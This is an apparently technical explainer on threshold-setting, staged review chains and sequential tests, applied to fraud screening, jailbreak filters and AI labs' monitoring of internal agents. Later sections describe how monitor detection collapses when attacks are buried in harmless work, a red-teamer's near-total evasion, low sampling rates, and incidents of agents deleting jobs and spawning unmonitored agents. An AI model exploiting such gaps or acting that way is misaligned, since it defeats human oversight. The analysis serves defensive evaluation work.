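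Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − *α*)ʲ *α*ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*. The operator picks a tolerance *δ*, such as 5%, and uses the smallest *k* that keeps this sum at or below *δ*.

The strictest choice is *k* = *n*, which puts the threshold at the highest harmless score. The sum then has a single term, (1 − *α*)ⁿ. If even that exceeds *δ*, no choice of *k* is good enough, so the calibration set must satisfy

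*n* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*)

When *δ* is 5%, a 5% cap requires at least 59 harmless cases, a 1% cap requires 299 and a 0.1% cap requires 2,995. For small caps, the minimum is roughly 3/*α*. Lonkar also gives 2,995 as the number of error-free tests needed to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1%.

The minimum is enough for the guarantee, but it makes the threshold stricter than necessary, which misses violations. The next table applies the binomial rule to a 1% cap with *δ* = 5%.

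| Harmless cases in calibration set | Number allowed above the threshold | Average true false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% |

Pramod and colleagues used test sets of 525 and 853 harmless transcripts, which could support caps no lower than about 0.57% and 0.35%, respectively. If many harmless cases tie at the highest possible score, the chosen threshold may equal that score, and then nothing is flagged.

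*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to stop AI agents that were likely to end in a wrong answer, with successful runs in place of harmless cases. Each run received a new score after every step, so the threshold was calibrated on the highest value each successful run reached. With too few successful runs, the algorithm sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm, which satisfies the cap but catches no failing runs.

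Violations mislabelled as harmless cause a milder version of this problem. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021), which extends the method of Tong and colleagues, showed that wrong labels can make the original method too strict, and corrected for this by choosing a lower order statistic. The issue arises whenever an operator saves time by treating a random sample of unread transcripts as harmless. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 2,995 has a 26% chance of containing a violation. If a violation has the highest score, it sets the threshold. The cap still holds, but the detection rate may fall sharply, so someone should read the few highest-scoring transcripts in the sample.

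The method can also cap the share of violations missed if violations and harmless cases swap roles. To be 95% confident of missing at most 10%, an operator needs at least 29 labelled violations. In the example, finding that many would mean reading about 290,000 randomly chosen transcripts. Violations found by reading high-scoring transcripts can't be used instead, because they score higher than violations in general. Tong and colleagues faced a similar shortage in forecasting state-led mass killings, with 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. Their results suggested that a 20% cap on missed onsets was reasonable for someone willing to accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other observations.

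### Filling the review budget

The capacity rule requires no probabilities, losses or calibration set. It suits a team of fixed size that receives its cases in batches, and for a given number of readings it finds as many violations as the ranking allows. If the team can read 1,000 of the million transcripts, the threshold is 80.

The operator can't tell from the rule whether the budget is large enough. Stopping at 80 makes financial sense only if a review costs at least $26.40, the average loss that a review in the next band would prevent. If a review costs $20, the operator should hire more reviewers.

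*Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), published by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, describes a bank that set its threshold badly. From at least 2009 until July 2014, U.S. Bank set its monitoring system to produce a certain number of alerts each month. An employee's notes described the number as based "solely on staffing levels". In 2012 the bank had over $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators.

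U.S. Bank had evidence that the limits were too tight. Its investigators regularly sampled transactions from just below the cut-off, and in November 2011 staff concluded that an average of 50% of those reviewed over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The bank ended these tests in April 2012 and kept the limits. A later review of past transactions, mostly from six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, led to 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity. FinCEN required the bank to pay the Treasury $70 million for this and other violations.

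The 50% is a rate of suspicious activity reports, which are not proof of a crime, rather than of confirmed violations. It's still far too high for a sensible cut-off, because under the cost rule, a team that stops where half of the next cases deserve a report is acting as if finding such a case were worth no more than two reviews.

It is safer to use a budget to decide which cases to read first than to use it to discard the rest. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Alert Scoring and Prioritization* (2021) suggests that banks use scores to speed up review of higher-risk alerts and to send them to more experienced investigators, while other staff handle the remaining alerts. A team that must drop cases can read a sample from just below its cut-off, as U.S. Bank did, and compare the share of violations in that sample with *c*/(*Ld*).

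Lonkar also combines the three rules, choosing the threshold that minimises expected loss while keeping error rates below fixed limits and the share of cases in review within capacity. When no threshold meets all the conditions, Lonkar argues, the system isn't fit to run without full review, and nobody should relax the limits after seeing the test results. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test this procedure on real documents.

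### Two thresholds and three actions

Some operators also want to act on the highest scores without waiting for a reviewer. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a scheme for screening payments with two thresholds. The system approves payments that score at or below the lower threshold, blocks those that score at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to an analyst.

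The cost argument gives the upper threshold too. Blocking a case unread costs (1 − *p*)*K* on average, where *K* is the cost of blocking a harmless case. Reviewing it costs *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, if reviewers never condemn a harmless case. Blocking is therefore cheaper if

*p* > (*K* − *c*) / (*K* + (1 − *d*)*L*)

If *K* is $1,000 and a review costs $20, this comes to about 33%. Only 6% of transcripts that score 80 or more are violations, so the operator in the example should not block any of them automatically.

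Deng sets separate limits on the share of fraud among approved payments and the share of legitimate payments among blocked ones. Unlike the false positive rate, both shares depend on the base rate of fraud. The system may approve or block payments in a score range only if a random sample of checked payments shows that the error rate is within the limit, with a margin for sampling error. All other payments go to analysts. Deng tested this on three public datasets of card, online and cryptocurrency transactions, with simulated checks and a 5% limit on errors among blocked payments.

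| Dataset | Fraud in test period | Limit on fraud among approved | Automated | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 3.7% | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | 0.15% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ | 6.3% | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100% because analysts also check some of the automated decisions. These results assume that fraud patterns don't change between the checks and the decisions that rely on them. Almost all the automated decisions were approvals, and automatic blocking was possible only on Elliptic++. A 5% limit requires a precision of 95%, which is hard to reach and to prove when fraud is rare.

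A limit on the fraud rate among approved cases does little if it is higher than the base rate. On a fourth dataset, of synthetic account applications, the system automated 99.3% of decisions with a 2% limit. But 1.3% of the applications in the test period were fraudulent, so approving all of them would have met the limit. A 2% limit would also let the operator in the running example approve every transcript, because only 0.01% are violations.

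Average workload is also a poor guide to staffing. On ULB-Worldline, analysts had to review an average of 46% of payments, but in the busiest 5% of periods they had to review all of them. Deng found that a team able to review 50% would have been overloaded in 40.8% of periods.

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) tried many pairs of thresholds and kept those that gave the highest F1 for each review budget. In a simulation with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the best F1 was about 0.93 when people reviewed 20% of cases, and reviewing more cases raised F1 by less and less. On scores from their own record-matching system, F1 exceeded 0.985 with less than 3% of cases reviewed.

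The second result is weak evidence, because they had no correct labels for those records. They calculated F1 by assuming the system's probabilities were right, so an overconfident system would have looked better than it was. They also assumed reviewers make no mistakes. Their advice for maximising accuracy is to review the cases with probabilities closest to 50%, where an automatic decision is most likely to be wrong. When violations are rare, hardly any case may reach 50%. The cases closest to it are then those with the highest scores, so the advice is the same as the capacity rule.

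Schemes with more than one threshold can also use order statistics. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package for classes ranked by importance, sets the thresholds one after another to limit how often it places a case in a less important class than its true one. Each threshold requires labelled cases from its own class. For a 10% limit with *δ* at 5%, the operator needs at least 29 cases from each class they want to protect, including the rarest.

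### Harmless cases missing from the calibration set

The binomial argument assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same population as future harmless cases. A thousand transcripts from ten users carry much less information than a thousand from different users. The guarantee can fail completely if the calibration set omits a type of harmless case that scores high.

Suppose the omitted type makes up 5% of harmless transcripts, and every transcript of that type scores above the threshold. With a 1% false positive rate on the rest, the overall false positive rate is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or 5.95%. Reviewers of the million transcripts would get about 59,500 false flags instead of 9,999.

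Random sampling makes such a large gap unlikely. A random sample of 299 harmless cases has a 5% chance of missing a type that makes up 1% of all harmless cases, by the formula that gave the minimum sample size. Gaps usually come from collecting the set another way, such as from a single week or from volunteers.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the effects of such gaps. The study examined how an inspector might verify that an AI company uses a chip only for declared work, and not to train a model secretly. A probe measured one chip's electric current. A detector learned the patterns of declared work from one set of recordings and gave higher scores to anything unlike them. Kimpson set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores in a second set of recordings of declared work.

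The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. When the detector had learned all three, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing training, including training disguised in several ways. On the test day, it flagged 0.6% of windows of text generation and 0.1% of idle time.

Kimpson then left idle time out of both sets of recordings. The monitor, which raises an alarm after several flagged windows, was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. In a separate test, the detector flagged every window of prompt reading when it had not learned that type of work. A threshold meant to flag about 5% of harmless work flagged all of one type, a failure that an operator would at least notice.

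The failure was much harder to notice when idle time was missing from the first set but present in the second. The detector still gave idle time high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to work perfectly. Adding the missing type of harmless work to the calibration set alone therefore limits false alarms but weakens detection. The score itself has to improve before the monitor can tell that work from training.

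A dishonest company could produce the same effect deliberately. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 in the second set, about 5% of the total, was enough to hide the training run that most resembled declared work.

Kimpson recommends testing the monitor on known training. This test would have exposed the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of windows of undisguised training. The test would not have revealed the effect of the 18 added windows, because the monitor still flagged over 99.66% of undisguised training. The test cases therefore need to be as hard to recognise as the violations the operator is worried about. The experiment used one chip and one small model, and the disguises were not designed to beat this detector, so the detection rates may not carry over to a large data centre.

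## Passing cases through stages of increasing cost

A team that can read only 1,000 transcripts can still use the threshold of 60 if a stronger, more expensive classifier first screens the 10,089 transcripts above it.

Suppose this second classifier flags 90% of the violations it receives and 5% of the harmless transcripts.

| Stage | Transcripts left | Violations | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
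| All traffic | 1,000,000 | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Scored 60 or more | 10,089 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by the second classifier | 581 | 81 | 500 | 13.9% |

If reviewers recognise 80% of the violations they read, they find about 65 of the original 100 in 581 readings. They would have found 48 by reading the 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts instead, and 72 by reading all 10,089. The second classifier therefore saves 9,508 readings and loses about 7 violations. Of the 35 violations that the chain misses, the score excludes 10, the second classifier excludes 9 and the reviewers overlook 16.

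The detection rate of the chain is the product of the rates at each stage:

*D* = *D*₁ × *D*₂ × *D*₃ = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 64.8%

Each stage also multiplies the odds that a transcript is a violation. The odds are about 1 to 111 after the first stage, and the second classifier multiplies them by 0.9/0.05, or 18, which gives about 1 to 6. Both calculations work only if each rate describes the cases that reach that stage.

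### Why the first threshold is low

If the first stage flags a case wrongly, the second classifier has to run once more and will probably clear it, but no later stage sees a violation that the first stage misses. Even with a perfect second classifier and perfect reviewers, the chain in the example could find no more than 90 violations, or 60 if the first threshold were 80.

The second classifier also makes more of the ranking worth examining. At $50 a review, sending the band of scores from 60 to 79 straight to reviewers cost $214,450 more than it saved. If the second classifier costs $0.10 per transcript, running it on that band costs $909. It passes on 480 transcripts, including 27 of the 30 violations, and reading them costs $24,000. Reviewers recognise about 22 of the violations, which prevents losses of $216,000. (This assumes that the second classifier has the same error rates in both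 bands, which an operator would need to check.)

Below some threshold, screening more transcripts still costs more than it saves. The transcripts scored below 60 contain only 10 violations, of which the rest of the chain would find about 7. Running the second classifier on all 989,911 of them would cost about $99,000, excluding human review, and prevent losses of $72,000.

Computing costs follow a simple formula. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per case, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *s* of cases, the average cost per case is

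*c*₁ + *sc*₂

If the first classifier costs $0.001 per transcript, the two classifiers together cost about $2,000 for the million transcripts, compared with $100,000 for running the second on all of them. When *s* is small, the first stage can easily account for most of the cost.

### Rates measured separately

Teams often test their second classifier separately, on ordinary traffic. Suppose that test gave a false positive rate of 0.5%. The team multiplies 9,999 by 0.5% and predicts 50 false flags. With the 81 violations, it expects a queue of 131 transcripts, most of them real violations. The actual queue has 581 transcripts, 500 of them false flags, so a team staffed to read 131 would get through less than a quarter of it.

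Both error rates can be correct. The second classifier would raise about 5,000 false flags on all 999,900 harmless transcripts. Some harmless work, such as a security engineer's work on malware, triggers both classifiers for the same reasons, so 500 of these flags fall within the 1% of harmless transcripts that the score had already flagged. The second classifier's false positive rate is therefore 5% on that group and about 0.45% on the rest.

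In symbols, if *A* is a flag from the first stage and *B* a flag from the second, the share of harmless cases that get both is

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)

The mistake is to use P(*B*) in place of P(*B* given *A*). The two are equal only if the stages make their errors independently.

Measuring each stage separately reveals very little about how many harmless transcripts both stages will flag. With false positive rates of 1% and 0.5%, that number could be anywhere from 0 to 5,000. It would be 50 if the stages' errors were independent, but the two rates give no reason to assume they are. The possible range for detection is much narrower. If each stage alone would catch 90 of the 100 violations, then both will catch between 80 and 90, and independence would give 81. Shared errors help here, because two stages that miss the same 10 violations lose only 10 in total. A team that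 multiplies the separate rates may therefore get the detection rate nearly right and the workload wrong by a factor of ten.

The team can fix this by testing the second stage on cases that the first stage has passed on. By the binomial rule for setting a threshold, a 5% cap on false positives at the second stage requires at least 59 harmless cases from this group, again with a 5% risk of breaking the cap. Someone has to read the cases to confirm that they are harmless, because 59 transcripts drawn at random from those scored 60 or more have a 41% chance of including at least one violation. The team should also repeat the test whenever it moves the first threshold, because that changes the mix of cases the second classifier receives.

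### A two-stage filter against jailbreaks

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures both cost and dependence in a chain of filters that Anthropic built to block jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The filters stop the company's Claude models from giving help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last stage is a classifier rather than a person, so a false flag results in a harmless user being refused.

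They started with a single "exchange classifier", which reads a response together with the prompt that produced it. It caught coded answers, such as one that calls a chemical a food flavouring, but cost 50% more to run than the previous system. They then put a classifier about a third as expensive in front of a newer exchange classifier. They set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and accepted that about 10% of all traffic would go to the second stage.

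The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation.

| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
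| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The final system needs about 40 times less computing than the single exchange classifier. Staging accounts for only part of this reduction. Putting two classifiers in sequence reduced computing by a factor of 5.4, but the newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software would have reduced it threefold without any first stage. The probe then reduced it a further eightfold.

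The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a "shadow deployment", a trial alongside the live service, in which the final system ran on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges it flagged would have ended in a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for an earlier system in 2025. In their table, which offers a closer comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more than either of the two systems before it.

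The table also shows how strongly stages can depend on each other. The single exchange classifier refused 0.038% of traffic. If the two stages flagged exchanges independently, adding a first stage that sends only 10% of traffic to the second would have reduced refusals to about 0.004%. Refusals fell only to 0.036%, apparently because the first stage sent on nearly everything that the second would have refused anyway. The comparison is rough, because the second-stage classifier was a newer model and some of the refused exchanges were presumably real attacks.

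Stages that use different information should share fewer errors. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people hired to attack the system, Cunningham and colleagues found that the main classifier's ranking agreed less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. Averaging the probe's score with the main classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, although the researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for the test. The final system therefore keeps the probe's score after the first stage and gives it 55% of the weight in the final decision, so a high score from the probe can outweigh a slightly low one from the classifier.

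The evidence that the final system is also harder to defeat is weaker. The last column of the table counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. There were only two in 226,000 attempts against the single exchange classifier, five in 569,000 against the two classifiers in sequence, and one in 198,000 against the final system. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the single classifier, there would still be about a 48% chance of seeing no more than one success in 198,000 attempts. The results do support the more modest conclusion that staging saved a great deal of computing without an obvious loss of detection.

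### Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents

A chain that ends with human readers has to discard far more cases. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described how it monitors the AI agents that its staff use for work such as coding and research. The monitoring is "offline", meaning it examines records after the agents have acted, so it can't prevent a harmful action but can lead someone to reverse it.

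Two monitors running on Claude Opus 4.6 form the first stage. One reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and flags 1.2% of the traffic it sees. The other also reads the prompt and flags 1%. A second stage removes 95% of the second monitor's flags, leaving about 0.05% of the traffic that monitor examined. A tool then summarises the remaining records and brings the most concerning to researchers, who read on the order of 50 trajectories (full records of an agent's work on a task) a week.

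The monitor that reads prompts used to answer without reasoning first, and that version flagged only 0.3% of traffic. The newer version flags about three times as much and did better on most of Anthropic's tests. The extra flags are manageable when a second stage removes 19 out of 20, but they would be hard to justify if every flag went to a person.

The monitor judges single exchanges, while people later in the chain read whole trajectories. If an agent's task takes 100 exchanges and the monitor samples 25 of them, a false positive rate of 1% per exchange gives the trajectory a 22% chance of at least one false flag, assuming errors are independent. In practice, false flags probably cluster in a few odd trajectories, which would lower that figure, but the rate per exchange always understates the share of trajectories that get flagged.

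Later stages can also lose real incidents that the first stage caught. Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers. Anthropic would like to see such incidents, but thinks these were probably lost because the second stage concentrates on the routes to harm that the company considers most dangerous. Each stage therefore needs to work from the same definition of a violation.

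Sampling acts as a stage before the first. The monitor that reads prompts covers a random 25% of the exchanges in which agents from the most common internal tools take actions, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and an additional 0.02% of all traffic. It also examines everything the other monitor flags. If the operator in the running example scored only a quarter of the transcripts, then however good the later stages were, the chain would find about 16 violations instead of 65.

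This loss is smaller for long trajectories, because they offer many chances for review and each prompt usually includes the agent's earlier actions. But at a sampling rate of 0.2%, there is only an 18% chance that any exchange in a 100-exchange trajectory will be examined.

A commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes much the same structure in Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. The monitor that reads prompts now runs on Claude Opus 4.8, the sampling rates are similar, and people still read about 50 trajectories a week. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents behind the report's higher rating for misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. In another incident, an employee's agent started other agents that were not monitored, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff learned of the incident from the deletion. Anthropic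 believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

A stage can also fail without anyone noticing. Contractors who rate Claude's answers used it for nearly a year, until April 2026, with the filters for biological weapons switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the same setting turned off the logging of flags, so nothing reached any later review. Anthropic could make up for this only by going back to the raw transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 scanned the messages people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. An operator that had stored only flagged cases could not have done this. Anthropic also searched 481 million stored transcripts in two stages for further cybersecurity incidents, and sent 9.2 million to the second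 stage.

### OpenAI's monitor of coding agents

OpenAI uses fewer stages to monitor the coding agents its staff use. A powerful model (GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI disclosed the system in March 2026) reviews cases from the start, and OpenAI says it covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The monitor receives everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and rates the severity of each case. People review the more severe ones. This design avoids missing cases through a cheap first stage or sampling, but OpenAI has to pay for a powerful model to read every trajectory.

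IT Brief UK reported that the monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories in the first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues its own hidden goals.

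If the total was 20 million trajectories, the monitor raised one moderate alert for every 20,000, or about 46 a week. That is close to the 50 trajectories a week that Anthropic's researchers read, but OpenAI's figure counts every case that reached a severity level, while Anthropic's tool picks out the most concerning cases for a small group of readers.

The number of alerts and the absence of severe ones do not give a detection rate. If the monitor had missed every case that belonged at the highest level, it would also have raised no alerts at that level. The deliberate tests could be more informative, because the testers know how many attacks they made and can count how many triggered an alert.

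OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others that nobody had reported. Treating this result as an estimate of the detection rate would probably overstate it, because the reports aren't a random sample of violations. Employees are more likely to notice obvious violations, which are also the easiest for a monitor to detect. The estimate would also be imprecise if there were few reports. With ten reports, a monitor that detected only 74% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of flagging all ten.

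### How many test attacks reach a person

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, criticises what both companies publish about these chains. Each company tests its monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions that an AI agent might take. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts get through the later filters to a human reviewer. It also objects to OpenAI's comparison with employee reports because employees may catch only obvious cases. It concludes that outsiders can't judge how effective either company's monitoring is.

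If the operator in the running example planted 100 typical violations and published only the first stage's result, outsiders would see a detection rate of 90%, although only 81 of the violations would reach a reviewer and reviewers would recognise only 65.

GovAI recommends that companies:

- report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment
- report what fraction of synthetic attacks the chain sends to human review
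- report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate
- report how much time passes between an attack and its detection
- make sure that the synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for

Multiplying the first three fractions gives the detection rate of the whole chain if the company measures all three on the same kind of attack. The time lag matters because offline monitoring limits damage only if someone can still undo it.

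The companies have published some of this. Anthropic's April document gives sampling rates for its main types of traffic and describes one test of the second stage. The company inserted five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four. GovAI asks for this kind of figure, but five cases are too few to establish much. Four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%, whereas 81 out of 100 would narrow the range to about 72–88%. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not run a similar test on the flags of the monitor that reads only the agent's output, and that it regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring the effect on detection.

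On coverage, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, that offline monitoring now extends to most other internal use of its frontier agents. "Most" is less precise than the fraction GovAI wants, but the wider monitoring addresses the gap that had left some agents unmonitored. On delay, OpenAI says its more severe cases go to human review within 30 minutes.

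How closely the attacks resemble real ones may affect the results more than anything else on the list. Anthropic's tests of the newer version of its prompt-reading monitor gave very different detection rates for different attacks:

| Test of the first-stage monitor | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| MonitorBench Hard, a public set of test attacks | 87% |
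| The same attacks after 200,000 tokens of harmless work | 63% |
| The same attacks with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% |
| Best strategy devised by a human attacker | About 0% |

Anthropic considers the test with harmless work before and after the attack less realistic, because its monitor runs many times during a trajectory and would usually read an attack before much work had followed it. The last row comes from a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who spent three weeks attacking the pipeline. Against that strategy, the quality of the second stage and the reviewers makes no difference, because almost nothing reaches them.

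Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to find such weaknesses without help. When asked to guess the monitoring's most important flaws, the models did not name the ones the company knew about. In a test, the monitor flagged 14 of 15 attacks that a model had written. The company also concedes that its defences rely significantly on secrecy. They would work less well against a model that someone had deliberately trained with instructions for evading them.

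## Deciding when the evidence on one case is enough

Each transcript goes through a chain of stages once and then receives a verdict. But an account keeps producing transcripts, so an operator who suspects its user has to decide after each new one whether to suspend the account, clear it or keep reading.

### How repeated looks cause false alarms

The simplest policy is to run the same test on every new transcript and suspend the account at the first alarm. Suppose the test has a false positive rate of 1% per transcript. If its errors are independent, the chance that a harmless account triggers at least one alarm in *n* transcripts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6% for ten transcripts and 39.5% for fifty.

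Cho and Sun (2026) prove in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* that false alarms accumulate over repeated checks even when the checks aren't independent. If each check has a chance of at least *c* of raising a false alarm, whatever the earlier checks showed, the chance of a false alarm within *T* checks is at least 1 − exp(−*cT*). For fifty checks at 1%, that chance is at least 39.3%. For any *c* above zero, a false alarm becomes certain if the checks go on forever.

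An operator who knows there will be fifty checks can make each one stricter. A false positive rate of 0.02% per transcript keeps the total rate across all fifty at 1%. But a test that strict misses more violations, and it evaluates each transcript separately, so ten mildly suspicious transcripts never trigger an alarm together.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that adds up the evidence and decides after every observation whether to stop. It compares two hypotheses by asking how much more likely the observations are under one than under the other. Suppose a classifier flags 30% of a violator's transcripts (most of what violators do is ordinary) and 5% of a harmless user's. The operator then proceeds as follows:

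1. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1.
2. For each flagged transcript, multiply the ratio by 0.30/0.05, or 6. For each clean one, multiply it by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.737.
3. Suspend the account if the ratio reaches an upper boundary *A*, clear it if the ratio falls to a lower boundary *B*, and otherwise read the next transcript.

The boundaries depend on two error rates that the operator chooses: *α*, the chance of suspending a harmless user, and *β*, the chance of clearing a violator. Any sequence of transcripts that ends at the upper boundary is at least *A* times as likely to come from a violator as from a harmless user. Violators reach that boundary with probability 1 − *β*, so harmless users reach it with probability at most (1 − *β*)/*A*. Setting this equal to *α* gives the upper boundary, and the same reasoning gives the lower one:

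*A* = (1 − *β*)/*α* and *B* = *β*/(1 − *α*)

With *α* at 1% and *β* at 10%, the boundaries are 90 and 0.101.

| Transcripts so far | Likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 flagged | 36 | Read on |
| 3 flagged | 216 | Suspend |
| 3 flagged, 3 clean | 86 | Read on |
| 7 clean | 0.118 | Read on |
| 8 clean | 0.087 | Clear |
| 1 flagged, 8 clean | 0.52 | Read on |
| 1 flagged, 14 clean | 0.083 | Clear |

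About two thirds of harmless accounts start with eight clean transcripts in a row, so the test clears them at the first opportunity.

Wald also gave an approximation for the average number of observations. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so the average number of transcripts is the average final total divided by the average change per transcript. On average, the logarithm of the ratio for a harmless account falls by 0.2005 per transcript and ends at about −2.22, which gives 11 transcripts. For a violator, it rises by 0.324 and ends at about 3.82, which gives 12. A test with a fixed number of transcripts would need 25 to meet the same error limits, and would suspend any account with at least five flags.

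The approximation assumes that the ratio stops exactly at a boundary, but three flags in a row take it to 216, well past the upper boundary of 90. An exact calculation gives averages of about 12 transcripts for a harmless account and 14 for a violator. The overshoot also makes the test more accurate than the operator asked for, so it suspends about 0.5% of harmless accounts and clears about 8.5% of violators. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis.

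The boundaries do not depend on the base rate. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a violator, an operator who reviews 100,000 accounts will suspend just over 90 violators and about 520 harmless users, for a precision of 15%. To suspend accounts only when a violation is at least as likely as not, the operator has to raise the upper boundary to 999. Four flags in a row would then be enough to suspend an account, and by Wald's approximation the average number of transcripts reviewed for a violator would rise from 12 to about 18.

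A graded score can replace the flag in this test. Each band of scores then has its own factor, so a score of 95 can move the ratio much further than a score of 61, although both are above a threshold of 60.

### When the assumptions fail

The error rates hold only if the operator knows the two flag rates. Suppose the classifier flags 15% of a security engineer's legitimate transcripts. At that rate, the upward and downward steps almost cancel out, so chance largely determines which boundary the ratio reaches. The test would suspend about 35% of such users and clear about 65% of cautious violators with the same flag rate.

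The multiplication in the second step assumes that transcripts are independent. If a harmless user splits one long task over three transcripts, the classifier may flag all three or none. Three flags then multiply the ratio by 216, although they are one piece of evidence and should multiply it by only 6. An account that begins with such a task has a 5% chance of suspension after three transcripts, five times the limit the operator set for the whole test.

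Users can also change. Someone who knows the boundaries could behave well for eight transcripts, get cleared and then start misusing the system. The operator can guard against this by starting a new test whenever the old one clears an account, but that brings back the problem of repeated looks. With a 0.5% false-positive rate per test, twenty tests in a row would suspend about 10% of harmless accounts.

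### E-processes and stopping at any time

An operator who wants to watch an account indefinitely needs an error limit that covers every future look. An e-process provides one. It is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1, never falls below 0 and has no tendency to grow if the account is harmless: whatever has happened so far, its expected next value is no higher than its current value. The likelihood ratio in the example meets this condition, because a harmless user's next transcript multiplies it on average by

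0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.737 = 1

Ville's inequality states that, for a harmless account, the chance that such a process ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. For the same reason, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. If the chance were higher, quitting at $100 would leave the gambler with more than $1 on average, and the game wouldn't be fair.

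The operator can therefore suspend an account when its ratio reaches 100, without setting a lower boundary or an end date. The chance of ever suspending a harmless account stays below 1%, however often someone checks the ratio and whatever their reason for pausing or stopping.

The limit on false alarms also holds when some of the assumptions are wrong. If violators' true flag rate isn't 30%, detection may be slower, but the limit doesn't change. Transcripts may depend on each other as long as a harmless user's chance of a flag never exceeds 5%, whatever the earlier results were. This condition fails for the security engineer with a flag rate of 15% and for the user whose flags come in threes.

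A long record of good behaviour makes later misuse hard to detect. After 100 transcripts with five flags, a typical record for a harmless user, the ratio is about two in a billion. If someone then steals the account, the ratio takes 14 flags in a row to reach 100, compared with three for a new account. Restarting the ratio at 1 every month would fix this, but each restart would raise the chance of a false alarm by up to one percentage point.

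Cho and Sun show how to build an e-process when nobody knows the flag rates. In the systems they study, one AI model proposes answers and another scores them until a score seems good enough to release the answer. Their null hypothesis, which corresponds to a harmless account, is that the system can't reliably solve the task. They collect wrong answers that scored highly and rank each new score against the scores of those answers.

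The rank gives a p-value, roughly the share of the pool that scored at least as high. A formula converts each p-value into a factor whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. One standard choice is 1/(2√*p*), which turns a p-value of 1% into a factor of 5 and one of 64% into a factor of 0.625. Three p-values of 1% give factors that multiply to 125, enough to pass a boundary of 100.

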